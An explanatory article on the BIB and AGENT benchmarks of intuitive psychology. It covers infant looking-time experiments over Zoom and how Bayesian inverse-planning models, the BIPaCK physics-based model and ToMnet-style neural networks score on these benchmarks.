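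The hidden-obstacle scenario reverses the inference. A screen hides part of the stage, the agent jumps behind it, and the screen then falls. An observer that assumes agents don't waste effort can infer an obstacle it has never seen, so it should expect one that explains the jump and be surprised by empty floor. In a control version, there is always an object behind the screen, but in the surprising video it is too small or has an opening, so the jump was unnecessary. A model therefore can't succeed just by expecting to find an object.

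In the cost-reward scenario, the agent takes on a harder obstacle to reach one object than to reach another, and the model has to infer which object the agent values more.

AGENT has 8,400 videos, which its designers combined into 3,360 trials: 1,920 for training, 480 for validation (checking a model during development) and 960 for testing. The test trials form 480 pairs, and the two trials in each pair have the same familiarization but different endings. As in BIB, the training and validation trials contain only expected endings. A trial has far less familiarization than a BIB episode, with one video in the first three scenarios and four in the cost-reward scenario.

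Shu and colleagues also asked 300 adults to rate how surprising the videos were in 240 of the test trials, with 10 people rating each trial. In every pair, the average rating was higher for the video labeled surprising in the answer key. A single adult's ratings put the videos in the right order 91% of the time. Individual ratings are affected by lapses of attention and odd uses of the scale, which averaging mostly removes, so a model that scores 95% hasn't shown that it understands agents better than people do.

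### Two kinds of generalization and two human standards

Gandhi and colleagues gave BIB one fixed split between training and test. Every model faces the same differences between its training tasks and its test tasks, which makes scores easier to compare. But when a model fails, the fixed split doesn't show which of those differences caused the failure.

AGENT trains and tests models on several splits of its trials. Some splits leave a single type of trial or a whole scenario out of training and test on it. Others do the reverse, training on only one type or one scenario and testing on the rest. Gandhi and colleagues consider the differences between AGENT's training and test sets relatively minor. That is fair for a model that has seen every type of efficiency trial except the one with a door, but it seems less fair for a model that has trained only on goal preferences and must then infer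 a hidden obstacle.

The human standards differ too. The adult ratings give a percentage for the same pairs that the models judge, so the two can be compared. They show that the answer key matches adult intuition, but not that babies share that intuition. When BIB came out in 2021, its answer key was based on earlier infant experiments that used other materials. Stojnić and colleagues later showed 11-month-olds a selection of BIB's clearest episodes, and the infants' looking matched the key on some tasks but not others.

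Infant data also can't provide a target percentage, because they consist of group differences in looking time. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no measure on which babies score 100%. A model's pairwise accuracy of 80% therefore can't be ranked against the result from a group of babies that looked longer at one ending.

Later researchers have mostly used BIB, partly for practical reasons. Bortoletto and colleagues also wanted to test their network on AGENT, but found that no code for the benchmark or its models was available. They tried to rebuild it from the paper, which was extremely difficult. As of their 2024 paper, they knew of no other group that had evaluated a model on AGENT.

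### What a pairwise score hides

Pairwise accuracy records only which surprise score is larger. Suppose one model's scores for the two endings are 0.50 and 0.51 in every pair, and another's are 0.1 and 0.9. Both have an accuracy of 100%, though the first barely distinguishes the endings. Hein and Diepold raise this problem and add a second comparison, also used earlier by Stojnić and colleagues, in which they convert both the models' surprise scores and the babies' looking times to standard deviations from the average for each task. This shows whether the difference between a model's scores for the two endings is large or small, although prediction error and looking time are still different kinds of measurement.

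Models also receive different information about the same scene. BIB comes with a data file for every video that lists the position, size and color of everything in each frame, with separate entries for agents, objects, walls, keys and locks. The networks in the original paper worked from the video frames, and two of them also received the agent's movements. Bortoletto and colleagues' network works from the data files instead. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that also uses these files and infers goals by reasoning about how an agent would plan. The main results for AGENT also come from models given the true state of the scene.

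A model that reads the data files doesn't have to find the objects in a picture or follow them from frame to frame, and the file identifies which shape is the agent. Babies have to work all of this out from the display. Changing how a scene looks can change a model's score a lot, even when the reasoning required stays the same. When Gandhi and colleagues showed their video network three-dimensional versions of BIB's scenes, its accuracy on the repeated-path version of the efficiency task fell from 99% to 66%. They think the network found movement in depth harder to predict. A model that works from pixels may therefore score low because its vision failed. If a model works from data files, even a high score measures only the reasoning that comes after vision.

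Finally, researchers define "surprise" differently for different models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combined three measures: how much the model's estimate of the agent's goal changed, how much its estimate of the agent's efficiency changed, and how poorly it explained the observed behavior. They needed examples of implausible behavior to weight these measures, and BIB's training set has none, so they generated 220 artificial episodes similar to the test episodes. Bortoletto and colleagues left this model out of their comparison because it used these episodes and because it makes strong assumptions about agents.

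## How did infants do on the machine benchmark?

Eleven-month-olds' looking times matched BIB's answer key on two of its six tasks. The infants looked longer when an agent switched to a new object and when an agent that had been efficient took a needlessly long path. On the other four tasks, Stojnić and colleagues found no reliable difference in looking time.

### Two experiments over Zoom

Stojnić and colleagues tested the babies at home over Zoom. Each session followed the usual looking-time procedure, and the last frame of each video stayed on the screen after the agent reached an object. Caretakers kept their eyes closed to avoid influencing the baby. The experimenter timed the baby's looking live, without knowing which trial was playing.

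The first experiment had 26 babies and 48 sessions, 24 on the preference task (which the published paper calls the goal-directed task) and 24 on the efficient-agent task. Gandhi and colleagues had already reported these data as a pilot in a 2021 workshop paper, which gives the average looking times. In the preference task, babies looked for an average of 8.5 seconds when the agent went to the new object and 5.3 seconds when it went to its usual one (p = .040). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if babies in general looked equally long at both endings, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below .05. In the efficient-agent task, babies looked for an average of 12.5 seconds when the agent took a needlessly long path and 8.0 seconds when it took the efficient one (p = .016).

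The video of the long path also lasted longer, so some of the extra looking in the efficient-agent task may reflect only its length. When Gandhi and colleagues counted looking from the end of the video instead of the start, the differences shrank and neither was statistically significant (p = .090 for preference and .159 for efficiency). They point out that this measure misses any surprise that begins while the agent is still moving.

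The published paper also seems to contain a misprint. It reports the efficient-agent result as F(1, 23) = 2.60, p = .016, but an F of 2.60 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .12. A t of 2.60 would give .016, and F is the square of t when two conditions are compared, so the correct F is probably 2.60² = 6.76. The workshop paper reports the same p-value, which suggests that the error is in the F.

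The second experiment is the better test. Stojnić and colleagues preregistered it, meaning they fixed the design and main analyses before collecting data. They made the two endings of the efficient-agent task equally long and balanced which side the preferred object was on in the preference task. They stopped when 32 babies had completed all six tasks, by which time 58 babies had contributed 288 usable sessions.

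The researchers excluded another 39 sessions, about 12% of the total, mostly because of technical problems or because the baby looked too little. They had not planned to exclude two of these sessions, but did so because the baby looked at one ending for more than 40 seconds. The people who identified these extreme values didn't know which task or ending they came from.

### Results on the six tasks

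| Task | Sessions | Looking times in the second experiment | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48 | Longer when the agent went to the new object | .049 |
| Multi-agent | 49 | No reliable difference, but longer on average when a new agent went to the other object than when the original agent did | .071 |
| Inaccessible goal | 47 | No reliable difference | .891 |
| Efficient agent | 47 | Longer when the agent took the needlessly long path | .008 |
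| Inefficient agent | 49 | No reliable difference, but longer on average when the agent stayed inefficient | .119 |
| Instrumental action | 48 | No reliable difference | .853 |

The efficient-agent result is the best supported of the six. The researchers found it again after removing the difference in length, and it narrowly remains significant after a strict correction for testing six tasks, which lowers the threshold from .05 to about .008. It also shows that babies can expect plain shapes seen from above to act efficiently.

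The preference result is weaker, with a p-value barely below .05, and wouldn't be significant after the same correction. But the first experiment found a difference in the same direction, and the researchers had good reason to predict it from Woodward's reaching experiment. So a false positive is less likely than the p-value alone suggests.

Across all six tasks, babies did not look reliably longer at the endings labeled unexpected (p = .133). The multi-agent task, where babies looked longer on average at the expected ending, pulled the overall difference down. A test of whether the difference in looking time varied from task to task also fell just short of significance (p = .051). The experiment therefore provides evidence that babies have two of these expectations, but it does not show that they lack the other four.

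### Do babies expect efficiency from an inefficient agent?

Stojnić and colleagues conclude more broadly that babies expect efficient action by default, even from an agent that has been inefficient before. This would favor Liu and Spelke's (2017) theory over Gergely and Csibra's, since the two theories differ on what babies expect from such an agent.

The inefficient-agent task doesn't establish this on its own, because its p-value was .119. The argument depends on comparing it with the efficient-agent task. If babies had an expectation only about the efficient agent, the needlessly long path should have increased their looking time more in that task. Stojnić and colleagues found no reliable difference between the tasks (p = .484). But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the two effects are equal, particularly if the test is too imprecise to detect a large difference.

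Average looking times in an earlier draft by Stojnić and colleagues can be used to estimate how imprecise the test was. The 45 babies in that analysis looked about 2.6 seconds longer at the inefficient path in the efficient-agent task and 1.5 seconds longer in the inefficient-agent task, a difference of about one second. Given the reported F of 0.49, the standard error of that difference was roughly 1.5 seconds. If babies had no expectation about the inefficient agent, the true difference would be about 2.6 seconds, which is less than two standard errors, so the test would probably have failed to detect it.

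In that draft, Stojnić and colleagues predicted that babies would have no expectation about the inefficient agent, and they called the results mixed. In the published paper, they report the same statistics for this task but treat both predictions as reasonable beforehand and then favor the default expectation. The draft's description fits the evidence better.

The order of the tasks may also have mattered. When the efficient agent came first, babies looked for about equally long at the inefficient agent's two paths (7.7 seconds for the inefficient path and 7.3 for the efficient one). When the inefficient agent came first, babies looked for about 11 seconds at its inefficient path and 8.3 at its efficient one. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that seeing an efficient agent first helped babies notice that the other agent was different. However, they divided the babies this way only after seeing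 the data, and each group had fewer than 25 babies, so the pattern may be due to chance.

Another explanation in the published paper is that changes to the obstacles in BIB, like the new obstacle in Liu and Spelke's test, may have prompted the default expectation, but only weakly or only in some babies. One result in the draft counts against this. Some babies saw the inefficient agent face a new obstacle in the test and others saw it with an open path, but this made no detectable difference to their looking (p = .872), though the groups were again too small to rule out a modest effect. Stojnić and colleagues propose new versions of the task that vary how the surroundings change.

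### Possible reasons for the other null results

In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the ending labeled "expected." Its novelty could explain why the difference was in the opposite direction from the answer key.

Stojnić and colleagues suggest that changed surroundings caused the null result in the inaccessible-goal task. The walls moved between trials, and in the test the walls enclosed the agent's usual object in one ending but not the other. Babies may have found the enclosure surprising. They may also have thought the agent was in a different place, and so not expected it to have the same goal. There is some earlier evidence that 10-month-olds don't expect someone to keep the same goal in a new setting.

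This explanation fits babies' success in the preference task, where the layout stayed the same. But they also succeeded in the efficient-agent task, where the obstacles disappeared or changed before the test. Perhaps changed surroundings matter less there because the scene has only one object, so a baby needn't remember which one the agent prefers. Stojnić and colleagues propose changing the obstacles in the preference task to see whether babies then stop expecting the agent to go to its usual object. They also suggest having the agent go around obstacles during familiarization, which might make its goal clearer.

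A simpler possibility is that babies never learned which object the agent preferred in the inaccessible-goal task, because the objects appeared in widely varying places. The test can't show whether they learned it, because the agent goes to the other object in both endings. A baby who hadn't learned the preference would look at both endings equally. Adding a third ending, in which the agent goes to its usual object, would help show whether babies had learned the preference.

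Infants may have struggled with the instrumental task because the tool, a key that makes a green barrier vanish, is unlike anything an 11-month-old has used. In earlier experiments, babies understood familiar tools, such as a cloth that brings a toy closer when pulled, or new tools they had first been allowed to handle. Stojnić and colleagues suggest making the key or the object change color on contact, since such changes have helped babies understand otherwise puzzling actions.

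Some babies may have needed more familiarization, based on one analysis in the draft. Looking time fell by at least half during the eight familiarization trials for 21 of the 48 babies. These babies later looked for 7.1 seconds when the agent went to the unneeded key and 5.3 seconds when it went straight to the object. Visual novelty can't explain this, because they had seen the agent go to the key throughout familiarization. The other 27 babies looked for less time when the agent went to the key (8.8 seconds) than when it went straight to the object (10.0 seconds). This analysis was also unplanned, and the pattern appeared in none of the other tasks. An experiment could test whether more familiarization matters by continuing it until every baby's looking time had fallen by half.

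### A later study with similar displays

Yasuda, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted BIB's code to study a different question in *15‐Month‐Olds’ Understanding of Imitation in Social and Instrumental Contexts*. They tested older babies over Zoom, so their results can't settle why the 11-month-olds showed no difference on four tasks, but they do show that such sparse animations can produce clear results in another group of babies.

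In one task, an agent copied the movements of a second agent but not those of a third. Babies looked longer when the copying agent then approached the agent it hadn't copied (p = .001, 33 babies). In another version, the same movement took the copying agent around an obstacle to an object, which changed color when touched. Babies looked about equally at the two endings in this version (p = .713, 32 babies). A direct comparison found that the two versions differed (p = .038). A claim that babies treat two tasks differently needs a direct comparison like this one, as does a claim that they treat them alike, which also needs a precise enough estimate.

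Yasuda and colleagues then checked whether the color change had distracted the babies. They added a color change to the first version and tested 32 new babies, who again looked longer at the unexpected approach (p = .006). The researchers excluded 29 other sessions, many because a caretaker interfered or the baby didn't finish, so remote testing loses a lot of data.

### The answer key and the babies as separate standards

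Gandhi and colleagues introduced BIB on the premise that babies develop this kind of common sense by the end of their first year. But on most of BIB's tasks, the evidence from babies is too weak to confirm the labels. A model that scored 100% on all six tasks would therefore match the designers' labels without reproducing the behavior of the babies who watched the same kinds of scenes.

Scoring 50% on tasks where babies showed no difference doesn't make a model more humanlike, either. The babies may have been distracted by a new shape or puzzled by the key, and neither reaction reflects a principle of goal attribution that a machine should copy. The null results therefore can't replace the benchmark's labels for those tasks, and those labels still rest on the earlier infant experiments.

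In the inefficient-agent task, the machine test compares two agents with different histories. The closest infant comparison was not statistically significant (p = .484), so it doesn't confirm the benchmark's label, but it is too imprecise to refute it.

The benchmark's answer key also covers scenes that the babies never saw. In the babies' preference test, both objects were exactly the same distance from the agent, but in some machine episodes the distances vary slightly. Babies also saw only two of the three versions of the instrumental task. The researchers left out the version in which the barrier blocks the object, which is the one that shows whether a model ignores keys and barriers.

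Researchers have nevertheless continued to score models against the full answer key. In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) compared six models on every BIB task this way. They also built new tasks. In one, they labeled an ending unexpected because it was less expected than the same ending in a related scene. They did this to keep the format consistent, although they cite unpublished research in which babies had no expectation about a similar scene.

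Comparisons between models and babies should therefore rely most on the preference and efficient-agent tasks. If a model fails either one, it lacks an expectation that 11-month-olds showed in nearly the same animations. Failing any of the other four tasks means that a model's responses differ from what the designers counted as correct, but it is still unknown whether they also differ from babies' responses.

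## How does a model with a built-in rational agent solve the tasks?

A model with a built-in rational agent contains a planner, which works out how an agent with a particular goal would probably act. To explain a movement, the model compares it with the plans for each possible goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built such a model, and it gets between 94.9% and 99.7% of pairs right on every part of BIB. It never trains on BIB's background episodes, but its designers built in most of the principles the benchmark tests.

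### Inverse planning

An ordinary planner starts with a goal and finds actions that reach it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works back to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, formulated this as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last term is the prior, how likely each goal was before the agent moved. The term before it is the likelihood, how likely an agent with that goal would be to move this way. The model multiplies the two for each goal, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

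The likelihood is the difficult part to calculate. Baker and colleagues use a planner, so their model can interpret movements in a maze it has never seen. A learner that estimated the likelihood by watching many agents pursue each goal would need new observations whenever the walls moved. The planner minimizes the total length of the agent's steps to its goal, counting 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one, so the best plan is the shortest open route. The modeled agent usually takes the best action, and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably it does so.

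One of their mazes shows what the planner adds. An agent walks around the end of a wall, and its possible goals include objects A and B on the far side. If the wall is solid, this early movement fits A and B about equally well. If the wall has a gap on the shortest route to B, the same movement is evidence against B, because an agent heading there would have used the gap. Sixteen adults who rated the goals made the same inference. The agent's path was identical in both cases, so their ratings must have depended on a route it could have taken but didn't.

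Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model with the adults' ratings. One version gave each agent a single fixed goal, and another let the agent change its goal on the way. They also tested a rule of thumb that the goal is whatever the agent last moved toward. The changing-goal version's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.97, the rule of thumb's at 0.96, and the fixed-goal version's at 0.82. The rule of thumb did well because it usually agrees with inverse planning when an agent heads steadily for one object. It failed when the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier ones were not, as when an agent had already walked past the gap.

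In another experiment, 23 adults watched an agent take one or more paths and predicted its path from a new starting point. A version that allowed the agent an intermediate goal, such as a place it always visits on the way, correlated at 0.96 with their predictions. The changing-goal version and the rule of thumb correlated at only 0.54. These results are good evidence that adults interpret simple movements roughly as inverse planning would, but no single assumption about goals fitted every experiment. The experimenters had told participants that the shapes were intelligent aliens, so the results can't show when people decide that something is an agent.

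### What the model learns about each agent

To solve BIB, a model must also learn what a particular agent is like from eight familiarization trials. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore made their model hierarchical. The upper level represents the agent's lasting traits, which are its preferences among objects and its value of β, and the lower level represents its goal and movements in a single trial. The model carries what it infers about the traits from one trial to the next.

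An agent's preferences are the probabilities that it will choose each object when it can reach all of them. The model doesn't know these probabilities at first, so it starts with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a plausibility to every possible set of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a uniform one. With two objects, an agent that chooses A nine times in ten is then as plausible beforehand as one that chooses A half the time. If the agent has chosen A in n_A of n trials, the probability that it will choose A next is:

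P(A next) = (n_A + 1) / (n + 2)

Before any trials this is 0.5, and after eight choices of A it is 0.9. It is still below 1 because an agent with a weaker preference could also have chosen A eight times in a row.

The model handles the ambiguity in Woodward's reaching experiment with a formula that counts choices of objects, not places. Its list of possible goals contains only objects, which amounts to giving "it goes to the left" a prior of zero. When the objects trade places, the model predicts that the agent will follow the ball. No evidence could have led it to predict anything else, so it hasn't learned that agents pursue objects.

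The model keeps separate traits for each agent, so it starts again at 0.5 when a new agent appears. It also removes any object the agent can't reach and rescales the other probabilities. For example, if an agent's preferences for three objects are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and walls enclose the favorite, the other two probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. With only two objects, the one still within reach gets a probability of 1.

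### How the modeled agent chooses its steps

Once the agent has a goal, the planner gives every available action *a* in every situation *s* a value, Q(s, a). This is minus the total cost of taking that action and then following the cheapest route to the goal. The agent chooses among its actions according to a Boltzmann policy:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum covers all available actions, so the probabilities add up to one. If β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β approaches infinity, the probability that the agent takes the best action approaches one.

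A step directly away from the goal, for example, makes the agent's path two steps longer than a step toward it would, because the agent wastes one step and needs another to undo it. The step toward the goal is therefore exp(2β) times as likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use five values of β from 0.2 to 0.8, so the better step is about 1.5 times as likely when β is 0.2 and about 5 times as likely when β is 0.8. Even the least efficient agent in the model has some tendency to approach its goal.

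The model needs no special principle for tools because its designers gave it the rules of the grid world, including what happens when an agent picks up a key and uses it on a lock. If a green barrier surrounds the object, every plan that reaches it begins with fetching the key. If the barrier is absent or out of the way, fetching the key only adds steps.

### A worked example of learning about efficiency

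The model infers β in the same way that it infers a goal, by asking which value would make the observed movements most likely. The arithmetic is easier if the agent chooses between whole paths instead of single steps. Suppose the direct path costs 4 and a detour costs 8, and that β is either 1 or 0.1, with equal odds beforehand. The values of the two paths are −4 and −8, so:

P(direct | β) = exp(−4β) / [exp(−4β) + exp(−8β)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−4β)]

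This gives 0.982 if β is 1 and 0.599 if β is 0.1. Only the difference in cost matters, so paths costing 104 and 108 would give the same probabilities.

The table shows what the model infers after eight trials of each kind.

| | After eight direct paths | After eight detours |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of those trials if β = 1 | 0.982⁸ = 0.865 | 0.018⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Probability of those trials if β = 0.1 | 0.599⁸ = 0.017 | 0.401⁸ = 0.0007 |
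| Resulting probability that β = 1 | 0.98 | Almost 0 |
| Probability of a detour in the next trial | 0.025 | 0.40 |

The last row averages over the two values of β. After eight direct paths, the probability of a detour is 0.981 × 0.018 + 0.019 × 0.401, or about 0.025. A detour is about 16 times as likely from an agent that has always taken detours as from one that never has. The model's result therefore matches BIB's label in the inefficient-agent task, which compares two such agents.

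The example also shows a limit of the Boltzmann policy. After eight detours in a row, the model still gives the direct path a probability of 0.60. No value of β can make the detour more likely than the direct path, because even an agent that acts at random takes each path half the time. The model can therefore infer that the agent is careless, but not that it prefers the detour.

In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe simulated the 1995 barrier experiment with an earlier version of inverse planning. In their model, the agent might want only to reach the object, or it might also want to pass through a particular point on the way. The model initially gave the simpler goal a higher probability. If the agent had curved around a barrier, the model gave a straight path a high probability once the barrier was removed. If the agent had curved with no barrier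 present, the model inferred that it wanted to pass through some point, and gave the straight and curved paths about equal probability. This matches the babies in the control condition, who looked about equally at both.

A wish to pass through a certain point explains repeated detours better than carelessness does if the detours all share that point. In the worked example, a careless agent would take eight detours in a row with a probability of only 0.0007, whereas an agent that wanted to pass through the point would take such a path nearly every time. If the detours have no point in common, a wish to visit one can't explain them. Adults in the 2009 experiments likewise inferred an intermediate goal when an agent repeatedly went out of its way to the same place, but not when its paths had no such place in common.

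BIB's inefficient-agent task can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both make a detour less surprising when the agent has taken detours before. It's also unclear what babies expect of such an agent.

### From expectations to a surprise score

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues calculate three measures of surprise for each test trial:

- **Change of goal.** The model compares its probabilities for the agent's goal at the start of the trial with those at every later moment, and takes the largest difference. It measures the difference by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. If the agent seemed 90% likely to choose A and then goes to B, the probability of A falls from 0.9 to about 0, and the total variation is 0.9.
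- **Change of efficiency.** The model does the same for β. In the worked example, one detour after eight direct paths lowers the probability that β is 1 from 0.98 to 0.70, a change of 0.28. One more detour after eight others changes almost nothing.
- **Unexplained movement.** The model finds the moment that was least likely given everything before it, averaging over all the goals and values of β it considers. It then compares that probability with the probability of the trial's opening scene. This measure can detect behavior that makes no sense for any goal.

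The model uses a logistic function, an S-shaped curve with a weight *w* and a bias *b*, to convert each measure *x* into a plausibility between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the three plausibilities, so an ending that is very surprising on even one measure gets a low overall score.

The paper gives the curve as 1 / [1 + exp(wx + b)], with a weight of −11.81 and a bias of 5.96 for the change of goal. Taken literally, these numbers would make an ending more plausible the more it changed the model's estimate. The formula probably lacks a minus sign. With 1 / [1 + exp(−(wx + b))], the same numbers give sensible results for an agent that chose A in all eight familiarization trials:

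| Test trial | Change of goal | Plausibility from this measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to A | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| The agent goes to B | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| A new agent goes to B | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| The agent goes to B because walls enclose A | 0 | 1.00 |

These four cases show how the model solves three of BIB's tasks. In the preference task, it has to rate a choice of B as less plausible than a choice of A. In the multi-agent task, it has to rate the original agent's choice of B, when it can reach A, as less plausible than the same choice by a new agent. In the inaccessible-goal task, it has to rate the original agent's choice of B as less plausible when A is reachable than when it isn't.

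The model has no expectation about which object the new agent will choose, which is exactly the response that Gandhi and colleagues wanted.

### Scores on BIB

| Part of BIB | Pairwise accuracy | What the model relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7% | Goals are objects, and preferences last |
| Multi-agent | 99.2% | Each agent has its own preferences |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7% | Agents choose only among objects they can reach |
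| Efficient agent, old path repeated | 94.9% | Agents tend to take cheap paths |
| Efficient agent, paths of equal duration | 97.2% | Agents tend to take cheap paths |
| Inefficient agent | 96.6% | Each agent has its own β |
| Instrumental action, no barrier | 98.8% | Fetching the key adds cost |
| Instrumental action, barrier out of the way | 97.0% | Fetching the key adds cost |
| Instrumental action, barrier in the way | 99.7% | The cheapest plan includes the key |

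The high scores are spread evenly. They include 99.7% on the part of the instrumental task where the barrier blocks the object, so the model isn't using the shortcut of ignoring keys and barriers.

The model scores lowest on the efficiency tasks, perhaps because it treats smooth movement as a series of steps on a grid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this loses precision, and small differences between paths matter most in those tasks. They also straighten zigzag movements into diagonals before giving them to the model, which may remove some false signs of inefficiency.

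### Objections to the result

The first concern is that the model reads BIB's data files, so it never has to find agents and objects in a video. When Gandhi and colleagues introduced BIB, they wrote that extending inverse planning to it was "not straightforward" because the method needed information that the benchmark did not then provide.

But symbolic input can't be the whole explanation. The neural network that Bortoletto and colleagues built takes the same files as input and scores at chance on the preference task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also report that a variant of their model, which first converted three-dimensional scenes into symbols, performed similarly on another version of BIB. They give no figures, so it is hard to know how much the extra step reduced accuracy.

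Bortoletto and colleagues object more strongly to how the model measures surprise. The networks they compare use plain prediction error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead fitted the model's weights and biases for changes of goal and efficiency to their 220 artificial episodes, and set those for unexplained movement by hand. They say they did the latter because the artificial episodes might not match the test and they wanted to allow for outliers, but they don't say which episodes guided their choice.

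This tuning probably matters less than it seems. If two endings differ on only one measure, any weight with the right sign ranks them the same way, and pairwise accuracy depends only on the ranking. The exact weights matter when the measures rank the endings differently, for example when an agent takes a clumsy route to its usual object in one ending and goes straight to the other object in the second. An experiment that removed one measure at a time would show how often this happens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned one and predicted that no single measure would be enough, but they reported no results.

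A deeper objection is that the model's assumptions match the benchmark's design. Nearly every row of the table above pairs a task with an assumption that leads directly to the right answer. The model's designers chose these assumptions deliberately, and describe the preference and efficiency priors as a response to the infant findings that BIB tests. If BIB's answer key had treated all agents as equally efficient, the designers could have given every agent the same β.

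Of the model's design choices, removing unreachable objects comes closest to hard-coding the answer. When the agent can reach only one of two objects, the model is certain that the agent will go to that one. A real agent might give up instead, and BIB's designers did not want an observer to be so sure, but pairwise scoring doesn't penalize the model's certainty.

The rest of the model is harder to dismiss as tailored to BIB's tasks, because the planner, the Boltzmann policy and the use of Bayes' rule were all in the models that Baker and colleagues tested against adults' judgments more than a decade before BIB appeared. Those models also reproduced the main result of the barrier experiment.

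Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that built-in structure allows few-shot inference, meaning that the model can draw the right conclusions about a new agent from a handful of trials. They also argue that people can understand why the model reached a judgment, because its workings correspond to ordinary ideas such as preferences and goals. They accept that this approach requires more work from the designer, who has to describe both the environment and the agent's behavior in advance. This becomes harder as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

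The hierarchical model does learn about an individual agent from only eight trials, but this isn't a fair measure of how efficiently it learns, because it starts out knowing that walls block movement and that agents approach objects. A neural network has to learn these facts from thousands of background episodes.

The advantage in interpretability is clearer. A researcher can check whether the model rated an ending implausible because of the agent's goal or because of its path. They can also change one assumption, such as whether each agent has its own β, and see which scores fall. The result shows that a few explicit assumptions are enough to solve BIB. It doesn't show that a model must have them built in, or that babies reason by the same steps.

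### BIPaCK adds a physics simulator

AGENT's scenes have ramps, gaps and walls of different heights, so a model has to account for how hard it is to jump or climb as well as how far the agent must travel. For *AGENT*, Shu and colleagues built BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), a model that calculates this effort with a physics simulator.

BIPaCK gets the position, size and color of everything in the scene from the benchmark's records or from a separate vision system. It then builds a rough copy of the scene in the simulator, with blocks for the obstacles and spheres for the agent and objects. The simulator is a different program from the one that produced the videos, and BIPaCK isn't given the original settings for gravity, friction or density. It has to try many possible settings, along with many possible rewards for the objects and costs for the agent's movements.

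For each combination, a planner searches for the path that maximizes reward minus cost:

predicted path = the path with the highest value of (reward for the object reached − total cost of the movements)

The cost depends on the force needed for each movement. Suppose one object is worth 10 to an agent and lies behind a wall with a crossing cost of 6, while another is worth 5 and can be reached at a cost of 2. The planner sends the agent over the wall, for a net value of 4 instead of 3. If a higher wall raised the crossing cost to 8, the net value would fall to 2 and the planner would choose the other object. BIPaCK runs the same calculation in reverse to infer rewards from the costs an agent accepts.

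BIPaCK then aligns the predicted path with the path in the video, so that a difference in speed alone doesn't count, and measures the distance *D* between them. The probability of the observed path is proportional to exp(−βD), with β fixed at 0.2. BIPaCK uses the training videos to estimate which settings, rewards and costs tend to predict paths well, and the familiarization videos to adjust these estimates for the particular agent. The surprise score for a test video is the average distance between the observed path and the predicted ones, with more weight on the more probable combinations.

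The parameter β has a different role in each model. In the hierarchical model, β determines how much an action's extra effort counts against it, and the model learns a separate value for each agent. In BIPaCK, β determines how much a path's distance from the best path counts against it, and its value is fixed. BIPaCK therefore can't learn that one agent is more careless than another, though AGENT doesn't test this. It could also rate an optimal path as surprising if the agent went around the left of a wall and the planner had chosen an equally good route around the right.

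The hidden-obstacle scenario needs an extra step because a screen covers the middle of the agent's path. Shu and colleagues remove the screen from the model's description of the scene and fill in the missing part of the path with a smooth curve. The model can then compare this path with the one its planner predicts given what was behind the screen. If the agent jumped over empty floor, the planner predicts a straight path, and the distance between the two paths is large. This is enough to choose the right ending, but the task seems easier than the one babies face. A baby who expects an obstacle before the screen falls has inferred it from the jump alone, whereas BIPaCK seems to evaluate the jump using a scene description that already includes what was behind the screen.

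When given the true state of the scene, BIPaCK did at least as well as individual adults on most kinds of trial. It made its clearest errors in some trials with a low wall, where it predicted that the agent would walk around the wall, but the agent jumped over it. Shu and colleagues traced these errors to an inaccurate estimate of the effort the agent's actions required. They also acknowledged that the model needs an accurate three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and a built-in account of its physics, which may not be available outside a simulation.

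## How did neural networks trained on the benchmark do?

Neural networks trained on BIB's background episodes nearly always expected agents to take efficient paths. They were much worse at tracking which object an agent wanted, and none of the six designs published between 2021 and 2024 did well on every task. Many of their errors come from rules that worked throughout training but not in the test.

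These networks are small by current standards. The three whose sizes Hein and Diepold report each have fewer than a million adjustable parameters. Their scores reflect what small networks learned from BIB's own episodes and don't indicate what the best models of 2026 could do.

### ToMnet

Most of the networks borrow from ToMnet, a design that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind*. They wanted an observer that would learn for itself how agents behave, without a built-in planner. In training, the observer meets many agents. It sees some of an agent's past behavior, predicts what the agent will do next, and adjusts its parameters to reduce its error. ToMnet has three parts:

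- The character net turns each past episode into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds the vectors together.
- The mental state net summarizes what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The prediction net combines both summaries with the current scene. It predicts the agent's next action, the object it will reach and the places it will visit.

The parameters stay fixed after training and store what the training agents had in common, while the character vector stores what is specific to the current agent.

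An experiment with random agents shows how much ToMnet's predictions depend on the agents it trained on. Each agent moved up, down, left or right, or stayed put, with its own fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with a setting α. When α is close to zero, an agent nearly always repeats one action. When α is higher, it mixes them. If an agent has taken an action n times in N observations, the best possible estimate that it will do so again is:

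P(same action next) = (n + α) / (N + 5α)

After an agent steps left once, the probability that it steps left again is 0.96 if α is 0.01 and 0.25 if α is 3. ToMnet's predictions were close to the ideal predictions for whichever population it had trained on, and were worse for agents from a different population.

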